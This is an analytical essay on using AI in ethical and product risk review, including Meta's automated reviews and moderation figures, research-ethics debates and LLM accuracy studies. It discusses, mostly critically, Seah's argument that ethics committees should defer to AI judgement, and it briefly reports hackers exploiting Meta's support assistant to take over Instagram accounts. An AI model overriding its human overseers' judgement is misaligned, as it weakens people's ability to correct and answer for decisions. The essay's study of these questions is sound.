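EPIC cites internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta later acknowledged that the guidelines were a mistake, as the Molly Rose Foundation (2025) noted in a further letter to Ofcom. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them, so they are poor evidence that people review better than software. They do support EPIC's worry about precedent, because a system that treated those approvals as correct would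 also approve the next such chatbot. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also report that Mark Zuckerberg largely ignored staff who objected to giving minors access to chatbots capable of romantic role-play, and he could have ignored an AI reviewer too.

### The missing accuracy figure

Meta has repeatedly called its automated risk review more accurate than the old process. Protti claimed "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" in the October 2025 memo and "dramatically better outcomes" in the March 2026 post. He gave no figures in the post or the published parts of the memo, and Meta does not appear to have released any elsewhere.

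"Accurate" could also mean several things here. A system that always finds the right deletion rule for a product is accurate about compliance. Protti's claim may well be true in that sense, because a heavy workload doesn't make software miss a rule. A user would care more about how many harmful features the system passes. Meta could estimate this by having experts review a random sample of the projects the system had cleared, from scratch and without seeing its decisions, and count the serious problems they found. It could do the same with projects that people had cleared under the old process. Meta already audits automated decisions, so it may have some of this information.

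The lack of a figure does not mean the system performs badly, and Meta does not appear to have published a miss rate for its human reviewers either.

### What Meta reports about content moderation

Meta does give figures for content moderation, which means deciding whether posts and accounts break its rules. It began using AI for this in 2017. In March 2026 it announced that it would use more advanced systems and rely less on outside contractors. Social Media Today reported that Meta promised to introduce the new systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. According to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*, the change would take several years, and thousands of contractors were doing this work at the time.

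heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, drawing on a *Financial Times* report, states that language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review, and that Meta aimed to raise this to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper's sources said Meta wanted to use the savings, worth billions of dollars, to help pay for its investment in AI. Meta denied this and pointed to the quality of the models' reviews. In its internal tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and caught 10% more violations.

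Employees who spoke anonymously to the *Guardian* in November 2026 described "skeleton teams", some cut to a half or a third of their former size, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). They said the AI systems misread context, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed. Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta* reports that one employee tried several times to raise a problem with a moderation team, only to find that the whole team was gone. The same employee said Meta was shedding both low-paid contractors and the full-time staff who handled complex cases. Users whose posts or accounts had disappeared found it harder to reach a person who could help.

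Meta replied by citing the same 13% and 10% figures and said that users could appeal. It denied enforcing its rules according to people's politics.

Both accounts could be true, because the 13% is an average and the AI system's performance relative to human reviewers may vary widely between languages. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes at the same rate in every language. If the AI system makes 25% fewer mistakes than they do in the languages used for four-fifths of posts, and 35% more in the languages used for the rest, it still makes 13% fewer overall.

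The figure also compares mistakes per decision. If people make 100 mistakes in a given number of decisions, the AI system makes 87. If it makes about 15% more decisions than people did, the total returns to 100, and at twice as many decisions it reaches 174. The employees complained that a fast system spreads each fault across more users. Losing human staff makes this worse, because a mistake that nobody reviews does more harm than one corrected within an hour.

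Infobae notes that Meta has not published how it ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and that no one has independently checked the results. The *Financial Times*'s sources said Meta measured performance inadequately, which Meta rejected. It is also uncertain which system the figures describe. By June 2026 Meta had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, yet in November its spokesperson gave the same two figures for its latest systems. The two models may have scored alike, or the spokesperson may have repeated older figures.

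The evidence on the employees' side is also limited. They spoke from experience of particular teams, and people usually approach them about cases that have gone wrong. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. (Several outlets gave the 2026 figure as 657, but Infobae says that total includes other companies' platforms.) However, the group can only count the cases it hears about, and some of the removals may have been correct or had nothing to do with AI. For example, according to Arab 48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), Meta said that most of the account removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules.

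Publishing the tests would settle part of this dispute. Within days of the March announcement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked the company to publish them. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in neglected languages and fewer horrifying posts for human reviewers to see. They also wanted to see how the models performed across cultures and in conflict zones, which an average result does not show.

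### Why judging a post differs from judging a feature

Even if Meta's moderation figures are sound, they say little about risk review, because the two tasks differ.

A moderator checks an existing post against an existing rule. For example, Meta forbids the sale of illegal drugs, so the moderator has to judge whether a post offers them for sale. That can be difficult, since dealers use code words and jokes can look like offers, but the moderator knows what to look for. The reviewer of the location feature doesn't, because nobody has used it yet. She has to imagine who will use it and what they will do with it. Most of the difficulty is in thinking of the former boyfriend, since writing a rule about him is fairly easy after that.

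Mistakes in moderation also come to light sooner than mistakes in risk review. If the system deletes a harmless joke, the user can appeal the same day, and a person can compare the post with the rule. Thousands of such comparisons give the company an error rate and examples for improving the system. Meta trains its moderation models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online. The harm from an approved feature may take a year to appear, and the police may never connect a stalking case with the map. If the reviewer blocks the feature, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. Seriously harmful features are also rare, so even a company that looked for misses in its risk review would have few to count.

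In March 2026, Meta released an AI assistant that advised people with account problems and could take some actions for them. Hackers later exploited it to break into about 20,000 Instagram accounts, Social Media Today reported. To foresee this, a reviewer would have had to consider what a thief might request from an assistant designed to be helpful. No published source describes how Meta reviewed the assistant, and human reviewers might also have missed the danger, so the case doesn't count against automated review in particular.

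Part of risk review does resemble moderation. Checking a product against the world's hundreds of data protection laws means applying written rules. Good results in moderation give some reason to expect that AI can help with this part, which people probably do badly when they are tired or rushed. Sherman was roughly right to reserve "nuanced" questions for people. But someone has to decide whether a project raises such questions before anyone has examined it closely, and a feature that lets friends see each other on a map sounds routine. In the process NPR described, the product team makes that decision, and in this example the team has six weeks left before launch.

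## Four positions on automated ethical review

There are four main positions on how ethical review should use AI. The boldest is that AI should replace or override human judgement wherever its judgement proves better. Another is that software should settle routine cases and people should take the rest, as Meta has arranged. A more cautious position is that AI may assist, but a person must judge every case. Supporters of outside oversight think an organisation's own review is inadequate, whether people or software carry it out.

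Most of the detailed arguments concern research ethics committees (called institutional review boards, or IRBs, in the United States), which must approve studies on people before they start. Like the reviewer of the location feature, committee members read a plan and try to foresee who could be harmed. Because they already have the authority to block a study, which many company reviewers lack, the debate about them is mainly about who judges best.

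### Deferring to the better judge

Joel Seah (2025), in *Should Research Ethics Committees Defer to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, answers his own question with a qualified yes. Seah, who works at the National University of Singapore's Centre for Biomedical Ethics, presented the argument as work in progress at an Australasian bioethics conference in December 2025. He proposed that committees should consider deferring to a well-built system trained for their work. His slides, *Should RECs Defer to GenAI in Rendering Ethical Judgements?* (2025), set out four premises:

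1. Research ethics committees ought to make appropriate ethical judgements.
2. They need moral expertise to do so.
3. At present they lack it.
4. Some kinds of generative AI will probably have more of it than most committees, and will therefore judge better.

He concludes that committees should use an AI system with moral expertise to help them judge.

The first premise rests on the law, which obliges committees to judge whether a study is ethical. They then approve the study, refuse it or demand changes based on that judgement. The second premise concerns moral expertise, which Seah defines as the knowledge and skill needed to identify the moral considerations in a study and weigh them when they conflict. He thinks intuition and life experience are not enough in some cases, such as a country's first trial in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, or a study of vaping in a place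 where vaping is illegal.

He supports the third premise by pointing out that committees appoint scientists, lawyers, religious leaders and laypeople but seldom ethicists or moral philosophers, and that the law does not explicitly require any member to have expertise in ethics. For the fourth, he assumes a reliable system that has comprehensive knowledge of ethics and can reason. He compares it to models that imitate individual philosophers, such as PeterSinger.AI. He grants that a committee that included Kant and Aristotle might do better.

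The conclusion mentions only assistance, which would leave a committee free to reject the system's advice, but the question in the title is about deference. The fourth premise connects the two, because if the system judges better, a committee that overrules it will usually make the decision worse. Seah's replies to objections confirm that he means temporary deference.

One objection is that committees should simply appoint ethicists. Seah agrees, but says they should defer to the system until they do. Another is that the system may be wrong. He answers that people are fallible too, especially clinicians who have to fit reviews around patients and teaching. The last is that members who rely on a machine will lose the ability to think critically, or never develop it. He answers that committees without moral expertise already serve participants badly, so they should defer to the system in the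 meantime.

The reply about human error shows that the system needn't be perfect, but the argument requires it to be better than the committee, which only testing can establish. The third premise is also doubtful as it stands. It appears in the slides both as the claim that committees without expertise inherently fail to reach appropriate judgements and as the weaker claim that they risk reaching inappropriate ones. The weaker claim is much more plausible, since a nurse with no training in philosophy can see that patients may feel unable to refuse a request from their own doctor. A stopgap can also last for years, because a university that gets acceptable reviews from software has less reason to pay an ethicist.

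Seah himself raised another problem in SPIRIT's *Chat-IRB*, an interview for an educational newsletter on research oversight. A committee that lacks the expertise to judge a study may also be unable to tell whether a machine's reasoning about it is sound. He saw this as a possible reason to defer to a system that had proved accurate, but also as a reason for institutions to work out now what expertise their committees need. He thinks machines have an advantage over people on bias, because people who learn that they are biased often can't correct it, whereas an institution can monitor and audit a system's outputs and retrain the system.

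Philosophers have a more general version of this dispute. According to preemptionism, a better judge's verdict should replace your own reasons, not be weighed with them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) rejects this and treats an AI system's verdict as one more reason, which you weigh with everything else you know.

The two views usually recommend the same action. Suppose that yes-or-no questions about a study have right answers, that the system gets 95% of them right and a committee member 80%, and that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the system is right about 83% of the time, so a member who weighs all the evidence will normally side with it. The views differ when she knows something relevant that the system doesn't, such as that the clinic recruiting the patients is the only one within fifty miles, so patients may be afraid to refuse. Strict preemption would have her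 set that knowledge aside, while the other view lets her count it, which gives the committee a reason to keep meeting.

Seah's argument could apply to companies, since many responsible-AI teams also have no one with a qualification in ethics. But not even Meta claims to defer to AI in this way.

### Letting AI make the first pass

A less radical proposal is to have AI do the routine work so that people have more time for hard cases. Simon Kolstoe, a bioethicist at the University of Portsmouth who chairs a research ethics committee, writes in *AI could transform ethics committees* (2024) that the study plans, or protocols, such committees read often run to hundreds if not thousands of pages. He expects that an AI system could read them very quickly, point out ethical problems and suggest solutions, but he would leave the decision to people.

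Review is also expensive. In *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026), who oppose handing decisions to AI, cite a 2023 report that put an IRB's yearly budget at between about $295,000 and $2.5 million. One leading American academic centre told them it had spent around $4.5 million in 2024.

Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, in *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?*, note that critics blame slow approvals on inadequate or inexperienced staff. Their paper suggests language models as an extra tool for screening proposals. *The Prospect of Artificial Intelligence-Supported Ethics Review* urges committees to help develop such tools. In New Zealand, the University of Canterbury's *Digital Humanities Research Network Seminar* (2026) presented a pilot project to build one. The university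 plans to train it on anonymised past applications and use it to sort incoming ones.

Supporters also hope for more consistent decisions. According to *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, some Japanese boards organise their comments by topic, such as study design or the balance of risk and benefit, while some reviewers elsewhere write little more than "no issues". A researcher who receives such a comment can't tell whether the reviewer considered the risks at all. An AI system could at least work through the same list of topics every time.

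But consistency has a drawback. When forty committees review similar studies separately, some may notice a risk that others miss, but if they all rely on the same model, they will tend to miss the same risks.

Zhao (2025) reports, in the *Science* article *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, the hope that language models will catch errors and omissions so that reviewers can concentrate on harder ethical questions. This could improve review as well as speed it up. Suppose a committee has 800 hours a year for 400 applications, or two hours each. If software settles 300 routine applications, people can spend eight hours on each of the remaining 100.

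Whether participants would be safer depends on how well the software sorts the applications. Suppose the 400 applications contain 50 serious problems, of which people now catch 70%, or 35. With four times as long per application, they might catch 90% of the problems they see. If the software sends them applications containing 40 of the 50 problems, they would catch 36, one more than before, even if the software misses every problem in the routine pile. If it sends them only 30 of the problems, they would catch 27, and the software would have to find at least eight of the other 20 to match the old result.

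Zhao reports that critics of using AI to save time in ethical review fear that reviewers will rely on it too much, that it will perpetuate biases, and that commercial review boards will put efficiency ahead of thoroughness.

Most of these proposals for research ethics give software a smaller role than Meta does. The software would sort or annotate applications before people review them, whereas Meta's system decides many cases that no human reviewer examines before launch. But if busy staff accept a tool's low-risk label without checking it, the tool is in effect making the decision.

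Some researchers have little access to a suitable ethics committee. *EthicAlly* (Steph Grohmann, 2025) presents a prototype that supports research ethics in the social sciences and humanities, where committees that work with biomedical models of ethics can be a poor fit. In some areas, researchers lack both training and a committee with the right expertise. An anthropologist in that position may have to choose between advice from software and no advice, and even a mediocre AI reviewer might then be an improvement.

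### Requiring a person to judge every case

Kolstoe accepts the argument from speed but holds that AI cannot make an ethical decision. He thinks AI could do much of the work of reviewing a study, which involves reading the documents, comparing them with guidance and suggesting changes. The committee must then decide whether to give a favourable or unfavourable opinion. An AI system may recommend one, but adopting a course of action and carrying it out is, for Kolstoe, "fundamentally human". An institution could order its committee to follow the AI system without question, but that order would itself be a human decision about how to use AI. He therefore thinks the danger lies in how people build AI into the process.

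Since this is a claim about what deciding is, more capable models would not refute it. Suppose people at a university decide once that software will approve every low-risk survey, and nobody reads the surveys afterwards. Kolstoe's distinction makes the university responsible for this arrangement but does not forbid it. An argument for requiring a person to judge every case needs a further premise, such as that an institution owes each participant a judgement by someone who can answer for it.

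Kolstoe also had a practical reason for caution. Hospital ethics committees draw on their members' experience with patients and understanding of cultural norms, and he found it hard to see how anyone could feed that into an algorithm. But he expected this to become easier as people found ways to encode such experience.

In *Chat-IRB*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) propose a detailed design for an AI system that assists a committee. They are concerned that some studies get a full committee review while very similar ones count as exempt, and that committees often lack a searchable record of their past decisions. A general-purpose language model would not solve these problems, because it has little information about a particular committee's rules or the people who live nearby. They therefore want each committee to have a model trained on its own decisions.

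An institution would first collect its past applications, consent forms, decision letters, minutes and policies, along with relevant laws and ethics literature. It would then choose an existing model, perhaps a smaller one that it could run on its own servers to keep applications confidential. Developers would fine-tune the model, or train it further, first on research ethics in general and then on the institution's own rules and decisions.

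The model could also search a library of these documents while composing an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, so that it could use the wording of a policy or an earlier decision instead of relying only on its training. Before using the model, staff would test it, partly by comparing its conclusions with the committee's decisions in similar cases. Later they would record where the committee departed from the model's advice and retrain it on those differences.

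Suppose a researcher wants to interview women who have left abusive partners. The system would help at four stages:

- Screening: it notices that the consent form doesn't explain how the researcher will store the recordings, and recommends a full committee review because the participants are vulnerable.
- Preliminary review: it writes a report that summarises the study, finds relevant guidelines and past decisions, and weighs risks against benefits provisionally. The human reviewers start from this report.
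- Consistency checking: the committee is inclined to let the researcher telephone participants at home. The system points out that the committee refused this in an earlier study, so members must justify the difference or reconsider.
- Decision support: during the meeting, members ask how the researcher could contact participants safely. The system searches the literature and might suggest a measure that Porsdam Mann and colleagues mention, which is to give contact details in a form that relatives won't recognise as connected with research.

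Porsdam Mann and colleagues leave difficult judgement calls and final decisions to people. They want clear rules on when human judgement takes precedence, training for committee members in how to question the system, and reminders in the system's output that it does not replace those members. They also want committees to tell researchers and the public that they use the system.

They acknowledged that committee members might defer to a system that sounds logical and authoritative, and that their critical skills might fade as a result. The public might also see the system's use as a committee shirking its duty. They had not tested the design and called for pilot studies.

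They are more optimistic about empathy, arguing that a model trained on past decisions would partly make up for its own lack of it because those decisions contain examples of human empathy. This is plausible for familiar situations, but less so for a kind of distress that no earlier application involved. If reviewers have often asked researchers to let grieving relatives postpone an interview, for example, the model can learn to recommend the same.

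Training a model on a committee's decisions also fits poorly with Seah's case for deference, although he worked on both. If most committees lack moral expertise, as he argued in his talk, the model learns partly from bad judgments. The ethics literature in its training might help, but testing the model against the committee's decisions would count it as wrong whenever it corrected a mistake. Seah told SPIRIT that committees should be free to depart from past decisions and should check them for bias, but a committee needs some of the missing expertise to know which decisions were wrong.

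Hosseini and colleagues want official guidelines before AI spreads further in the committees that oversee research on people, animals and engineered genetic material. They think people must always make the final decision, because it involves value judgements that nobody should hand to a machine. They also want regulations to specify that an AI system cannot vote or count towards a committee's quorum.

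They do not think a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part somewhere in an automated process, is enough. As evidence, they cite retracted scientific papers whose AI-introduced errors, including a nonsensical picture of a rat, got past authors, editors and reviewers. They want people to be in charge and accountable, and experts in each field to identify tasks that nobody may delegate.

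They suggest using AI after people have finished their review, to look for problems the reviewers missed or decisions that don't match earlier ones. Reviewers who have already formed a view are less likely to adopt the AI's summary as their own, but they save little time because they still have to read everything. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also want a person to judge every case, but would have reviewers start with the AI's report.

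Hosseini and colleagues think mistakes in ethical review are harder to catch than mistakes in published research. Anyone can criticise a published paper, but committees keep applications confidential, so outsiders may learn of an error only when someone gets hurt. Company product reviews are usually confidential too.

One of their examples is Ellen Roche, who died after taking part in a trial at Johns Hopkins University. Federal investigators blamed her death partly on an inadequate review of the literature on the drug's risks. No AI was involved in that mistake, and a good search tool might have helped prevent it. Hosseini and colleagues respond that human error does not justify tools that introduce more errors or different ones. That is right if the tools do more harm than good overall, but a tool that introduced a few errors of a new kind and prevented many old ones could still make participants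 safer.

Hosseini and colleagues also warn that if researchers write applications with a company's model and committees review them with a model from the same company, the reviewing model might be too favourable to the text. A committee could reduce this risk by using a different company's model, provided it knew which one the researcher had used. That is one reason to require disclosure, and Hosseini and colleagues list what researchers and reviewers should disclose among the questions that guidelines need to answer.

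Two of them work for Advarra, a company that sells research reviews and promoted the paper in *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026). Advarra might gain from cheaper automated reviews, but also from a rule that keeps expert reviewers necessary, so it is hard to say how this interest would influence their views.

*Generative AI in animals in science*, a letter to the British minister Lord Hanson, also warns that there are no clear norms for using generative AI in ethical review documents and that problems are likely without them. Newcastle University's *Ethics Guidance Note AI and Research Ethics* is stricter and tells reviewers that AI tools are not appropriate for ethical review. Its reasons are data protection and confidentiality, which apply mainly to tools that send applications to an outside company. Running a model on the university's own servers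 would address much of this objection.

### Putting oversight outside the company

All the arrangements so far let an organisation run its own review. Meta's Oversight Board, whose members come from outside the company, thinks that is not enough for content moderation. The Board's co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, responded to Meta's March 2026 plans by calling independent and transparent oversight necessary "regardless of whether content moderation is conducted by people or by artificial intelligence".

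They worried that language models would in effect decide which posts stay up without necessarily being designed around human rights. They asked for regular audits based on how the models perform in practice.

On 1 October 2026 the Board addressed AI developers more generally in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The same day, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it announced research to guide companies that use language models in moderation.

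The case for outside oversight also applies to product review. An accurate AI reviewer might have objected to Bing Image Creator, as Microsoft's ethics team did, but Microsoft could have ignored it just as easily. A regulator or an outside board with binding powers would have been harder to ignore.

The Board cites its own record as evidence that such oversight works. Meta must follow the Board's decisions about individual posts, but it only has to respond publicly to broader recommendations. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. That is a substantial share for advice the company could have refused. But the percentage counts a small change in wording the same as a major reform, and Meta may have rejected the most burdensome recommendations.

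The Board also depends on Meta for money. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that the company allocated $13 million, enough to keep the Board running through at least 2028, after considering whether to abandon it. The Board may well judge each case freely, but it knows that Meta can decline to renew its funding. A state-funded regulator would not have that particular problem.

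Outside bodies also can't easily examine everything. The Oversight Board hears selected cases, usually after Meta has made a decision, while Meta conducts tens of thousands of product reviews a year. Meta would still have to do most of those reviews itself, so supporters of outside oversight can also have a view on how much of that work AI should do. The British charities that wrote to Ofcom, for example, asked the regulator to discourage automated risk assessments.

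American committees that oversee research with engineered genetic material must include at least two members from the local community who have no other tie to the institution. Hosseini and colleagues argue that AI cannot replace these members. An AI might have as much information about the risks of a leak as they do, but it would not live near the laboratory.

### Where the positions part

The positions differ on four points, some factual and some moral.

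Deferring to an AI system makes sense only if it judges better than the people it would overrule. Using it for a first pass requires less reliability, because it mainly has to recognise which cases it can safely settle without a person. Hosseini and colleagues doubt that current systems can do either when the answer depends on local circumstances.

People also disagree about how useful human checks are. Requiring human reviewers to judge every case protects the public if they usually notice when the machine is wrong. If they mostly accept its advice, the requirement adds delay and a formal sign-off but catches few errors. It may matter whether reviewers see the advice before or after forming their own view.

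Accountability is partly a moral question. Kolstoe believes that a human must make the final decision. Hosseini and colleagues believe this too, and add that this person must be answerable for the decision. Someone who cares only about preventing harm might accept a system that nobody can hold accountable, provided it harms fewer people. Accountability is also a practical question, because a person who signs thousands of automated decisions may not be able to answer for them.

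Finally, supporters of outside oversight think independence matters because even an accurate reviewer is of limited use if the company can suppress its findings or replace it. They would say this of both employees and AI systems, but a company controls the two differently, since it can dismiss an employee and rewrite an AI system's instructions.

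## How AI performs at reviewing research proposals

Whether a committee should defer to an AI reviewer, or let it do a first pass, depends on how well the AI reviews. Meta has published no figures on how well its system does this, so the best evidence comes from research ethics. Research ethics committees work from written applications, apply published rules and keep records of their decisions, so researchers can give an AI system the same documents and check its assessments.

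The results carry over only partly to a company's product review. An application to an ethics committee has to state who will take part, what will happen to them, what could go wrong and how they will consent. The specification for the location feature doesn't cover how a former boyfriend might misuse it. A study also enrols a limited number of people who have usually agreed to take part, while a product may reach millions who use it in ways its makers never planned. A research protocol gives an AI reviewer more of the information it needs than a product specification does, so its scores on protocols probably overstate how well it would review products at a technology company.

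### Three tasks of rising difficulty

The studies test different tasks, and some of these are much harder than others. Mori, Watanabe and Kosugi (2025), in *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research*, made up a study that shows the difference. Doctors take spinal fluid from 100 people with dementia to find out whether certain proteins are related to how fast their minds decline. A reviewer of this study has to do three things:

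- Extraction: find what the documents state, such as how many people will take part and which risks the consent form mentions.
- Checking for omissions: compare the documents with a list of what they should contain, and notice, for example, that nobody has explained who will consent for a patient who can't.
- Weighing: decide whether knowledge that may help future patients justifies putting a needle into the spines of people who may not understand why.

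Extraction questions can be answered from the text. Checking for omissions also has a right answer if the checklist is good. But two people can agree on every fact in a protocol and still disagree about whether the study should go ahead.

### Finding what the documents state

*Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, a Japanese pilot study by Fukataki and colleagues, tested only how well AI models extract information from Japanese research protocols and consent forms. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o, summarised the aims and background, the design, and the risks and benefits of the research. The researchers ran each task ten times, and one assessor compared the output with the original text. Both models got the design and the risks and benefits right every time. On the aims and background, GPT-4o was fully right in eight runs and GPT-4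 in three, and both were partly right in the rest.

Those scores are high, but ten runs of one task show that a model is consistent, not that it would cope with other documents. The results also depended on the instructions. When the prompt specified where to look and how to set out the answer, GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to participants in every run: closer follow-up and more treatment options. With an ordinary prompt, it listed three to eight, including lower costs and a better quality of life. A committee that relied on the longer list might think the study did more for patients than its protocol described.

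In one seemingly minor error, the model shortened "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab". In Japan, "BS" marks a biosimilar, a close copy of the original cancer drug from another manufacturer, and a committee would want to know which drug patients were getting. Fukataki and colleagues did not compare the models with a human committee, and left the question of whether AI can judge a study to a later phase of their project.

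*Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger test, in which the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim used a system it had built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before the company reuses data from a trial in other research, its staff have to check what the participants agreed to. The system answers 21 questions about each consent form, such as whether independent researchers may use the data, and the company's experts supplied the correct answers for comparison. On the first 438 forms, the system was right 81.6% of the time and took about two minutes per form, compared with about seven for people. The team then tested it on another 488 forms, improving the instructions three times, and accuracy reached 92.1% on the last 104.

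These averages make the system look more dependable than it was on individual forms. It answered all 21 questions correctly on only 186 of the 488 forms (38%). If the errors had been spread at random, only about one form in ten would have been fully correct, so the errors must have clustered in particular forms. The system got every answer right on all 10 Norwegian forms and 32 of the 39 Polish ones, but on only 6 of the 51 Korean forms and 1 of the 15 Japanese ones.

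The system did worst at identifying whether a form contained any other restriction on reusing the data, which may be the question that matters most to participants. Of the 488 forms, 108 contained such a restriction, and the system found 10 of them. It also reported restrictions in 43 forms that had none. Its accuracy on this question was 71%, whereas always answering "no restriction" would have scored 78%. These figures pool all four rounds of testing. Accuracy rose to 84% in the last round, but if few of those forms contained a restriction, the system could have missed a large share of them and still reached that score.

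When the system misses a restriction, the company may reuse a patient's data after promising not to. Amugongo and colleagues explain that restrictions have no standard phrasing and that human reviewers also find them hard to spot. Ethics reviewers often face the same difficulty, because researchers don't describe risks in the words reviewers look for.

Nearly half of the system's wrong answers came from cases where the form did not address the question and the model inferred permission or a prohibition from another passage. This kind of error would be more serious in a reviewer whose job is to notice what an application leaves out than in someone extracting facts.

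### Noticing what is missing or wrong

The preprint *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested whether AI can check documents against a standard. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot each examined the participant information sheets from six clinical trial applications. Britain's Health Research Authority sets standards for these sheets, which tell people what a study involves. Each model answered 32 set questions, and two blinded reviewers assessed the answers. Claude was the most accurate, found the most departures from the guidance and made up the least information. The reviewers rated 77.6% of its answers "very good", compared with 56.7% for ChatGPT and 45.2% for Copilot.

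When products on sale at the same time differ that much, a committee's choice of software could matter as much as its decision to use AI. *Generative AI in animals in science*, the letter from Britain's Animals in Science Committee, cites evidence of a similar gap in fabrication rates, with the most reliable models making something up in one response in 200 and the least reliable in almost a third. Even at the lower rate, a check with 32 questions would contain a fabrication about one time in seven. The committee warned that a single false reference could be disastrous if someone used it to justify a licence.

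Writing the 32 questions was also part of the reviewing. Grohmann recounts that when Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan tested several models, the models sometimes missed crucial ethical issues but could generally find them after a more specific question, such as how the consent form should be designed. Someone who knows to ask that has already partly identified the problem. A checklist lets an expert ask such questions once for thousands of applications, which works well for recurring problems but helps less with harms the expert didn't think of.

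ADA News' *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI* summarises another favourable result. Three AI platforms reviewed ten case studies and, according to the investigators, effectively identified conflicts of interest, vulnerable participants and breaches of good clinical practice. The summary gives no count of misses or false alarms, so it is hard to tell how effective the platforms were.

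Mori and colleagues put 11 short, open questions, rather than a checklist, to a January 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, and two research ethics experts discussed the answers. Most of the questions were about invented studies, each described in no more than about 100 words because the model could not process a full research plan. The model gave some relevant advice. It mentioned headaches and infections for a spinal fluid study, and it recommended monitoring for side effects in a study that gave a skin cancer drug to people with pancreatic cancer.

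Much of the rest could have applied to almost any study. The model gave nearly the same list of headings for a blood test study of people with dementia as for a brain scan study of people with depression. It listed placebos as an issue in the dementia study, which had none. For both studies, it recommended not recruiting only from vulnerable groups, although each study was about such a group. It did not mention that the depressed patients would have to spend one or two hours on a test of more than 50 questions. Mori and colleagues concluded that the model offered limited ethical insight but could prompt reviewers to look at a study again.

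Grohmann got much better results in 2025 with EthicAlly, the prototype for social scientists, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researcher enters a proposal, the field and the country, and within about a minute receives a report that covers principles such as consent and confidentiality, suggests changes and scores the ethical risk from 1 to 5. Grohmann had Claude write the first version of its own instructions because she thought the model could best identify what information it needed. She later added her own principles, including attention to a study's political setting.

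Grohmann tested EthicAlly on 25 fictional proposals that she had GPT-4o write, each with a particular ethical problem built in. EthicAlly found the intended problem in 24. In one of these, a hospital doctor wanted to interview patients recovering from joint replacements. The proposal included a careful consent procedure and an assurance that refusing would not affect anyone's care, but the doctor was also the consultant in charge of the ward. EthicAlly flagged that patients who depend on a doctor for treatment may not feel free to refuse him, even with that assurance. The proposal it missed was a plan to offer homeless people incentives to take jobs. Grohmann saw the plan as an attempt to make them conform, while EthicAlly treated it as benign, as she admits many human reviewers would have.

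The score of 24 out of 25 is impressive, but it measures only missed problems, so a reviewer that raised every conceivable objection to every proposal would do at least as well. EthicAlly's report on the hospital study listed many further concerns, and suggested that the researchers consider excluding patients whose painkillers might impair their judgement. Because the patients were recovering from hip and knee replacements, this could exclude much of the sample. To measure false alarms, Grohmann would need to test EthicAlly on proposals that experts had found sound.

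The proposals may also have been easier to review than real ones. The hospital proposal states that the interviewer runs the ward. A real applicant might leave that out, and the reviewer would have to think to ask. Grohmann acknowledges that proposals written by AI may lack the mistakes and complications of human ones, and she plans to use human ones next.

### Comparing AI with human ethicists

Unlike the tests described so far, *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025) compared AI and human reports on the same proposal. In this real proposal, a research group wanted to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products online, and study how the language in them had changed. One of the two human reviewers had worked on the ethics of clinical trials for more than ten years, and the other was a philosophy professor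 who had served on ethics committees. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed the proposal five times, with almost the same instructions. Hey and colleagues then sorted everything the twelve reports raised into 15 issues.

The table gives the number of reports that raised some of these issues.

| Issue | Ethicists (2 reports) | GPT-4o (5 reports) | Claude (5 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
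| Vulnerability of the children | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Bias in the collected data | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Grounds for not seeking consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Unfair selection of subjects | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Security of the stored data | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Fit between question and methods | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Environmental cost of AI tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether this is research on people at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |

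All ten AI reports raised the three issues the ethicists agreed on, and seven also raised data security, which neither ethicist mentioned. This is good evidence that a researcher with no ethicist to consult could learn something from a free chatbot, which is the use Hey and colleagues recommend. But the evidence comes from a single proposal, and they call for tests on many more.

GPT-4o raised unfair selection of subjects every time and Claude never did. Claude would not have raised it on another run, so a committee that wants a second opinion from AI should use a different model.

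The clinical trials ethicist asked whether the project counted as research on human subjects, because the researchers would only collect public videos and would not contact anyone. None of the AI reports included this question, though the answer determines which consent rules apply and so affects several of the other issues. The models may have omitted it because their instructions implied that they were reviewing an ordinary study, but the ethicists had much the same instructions.

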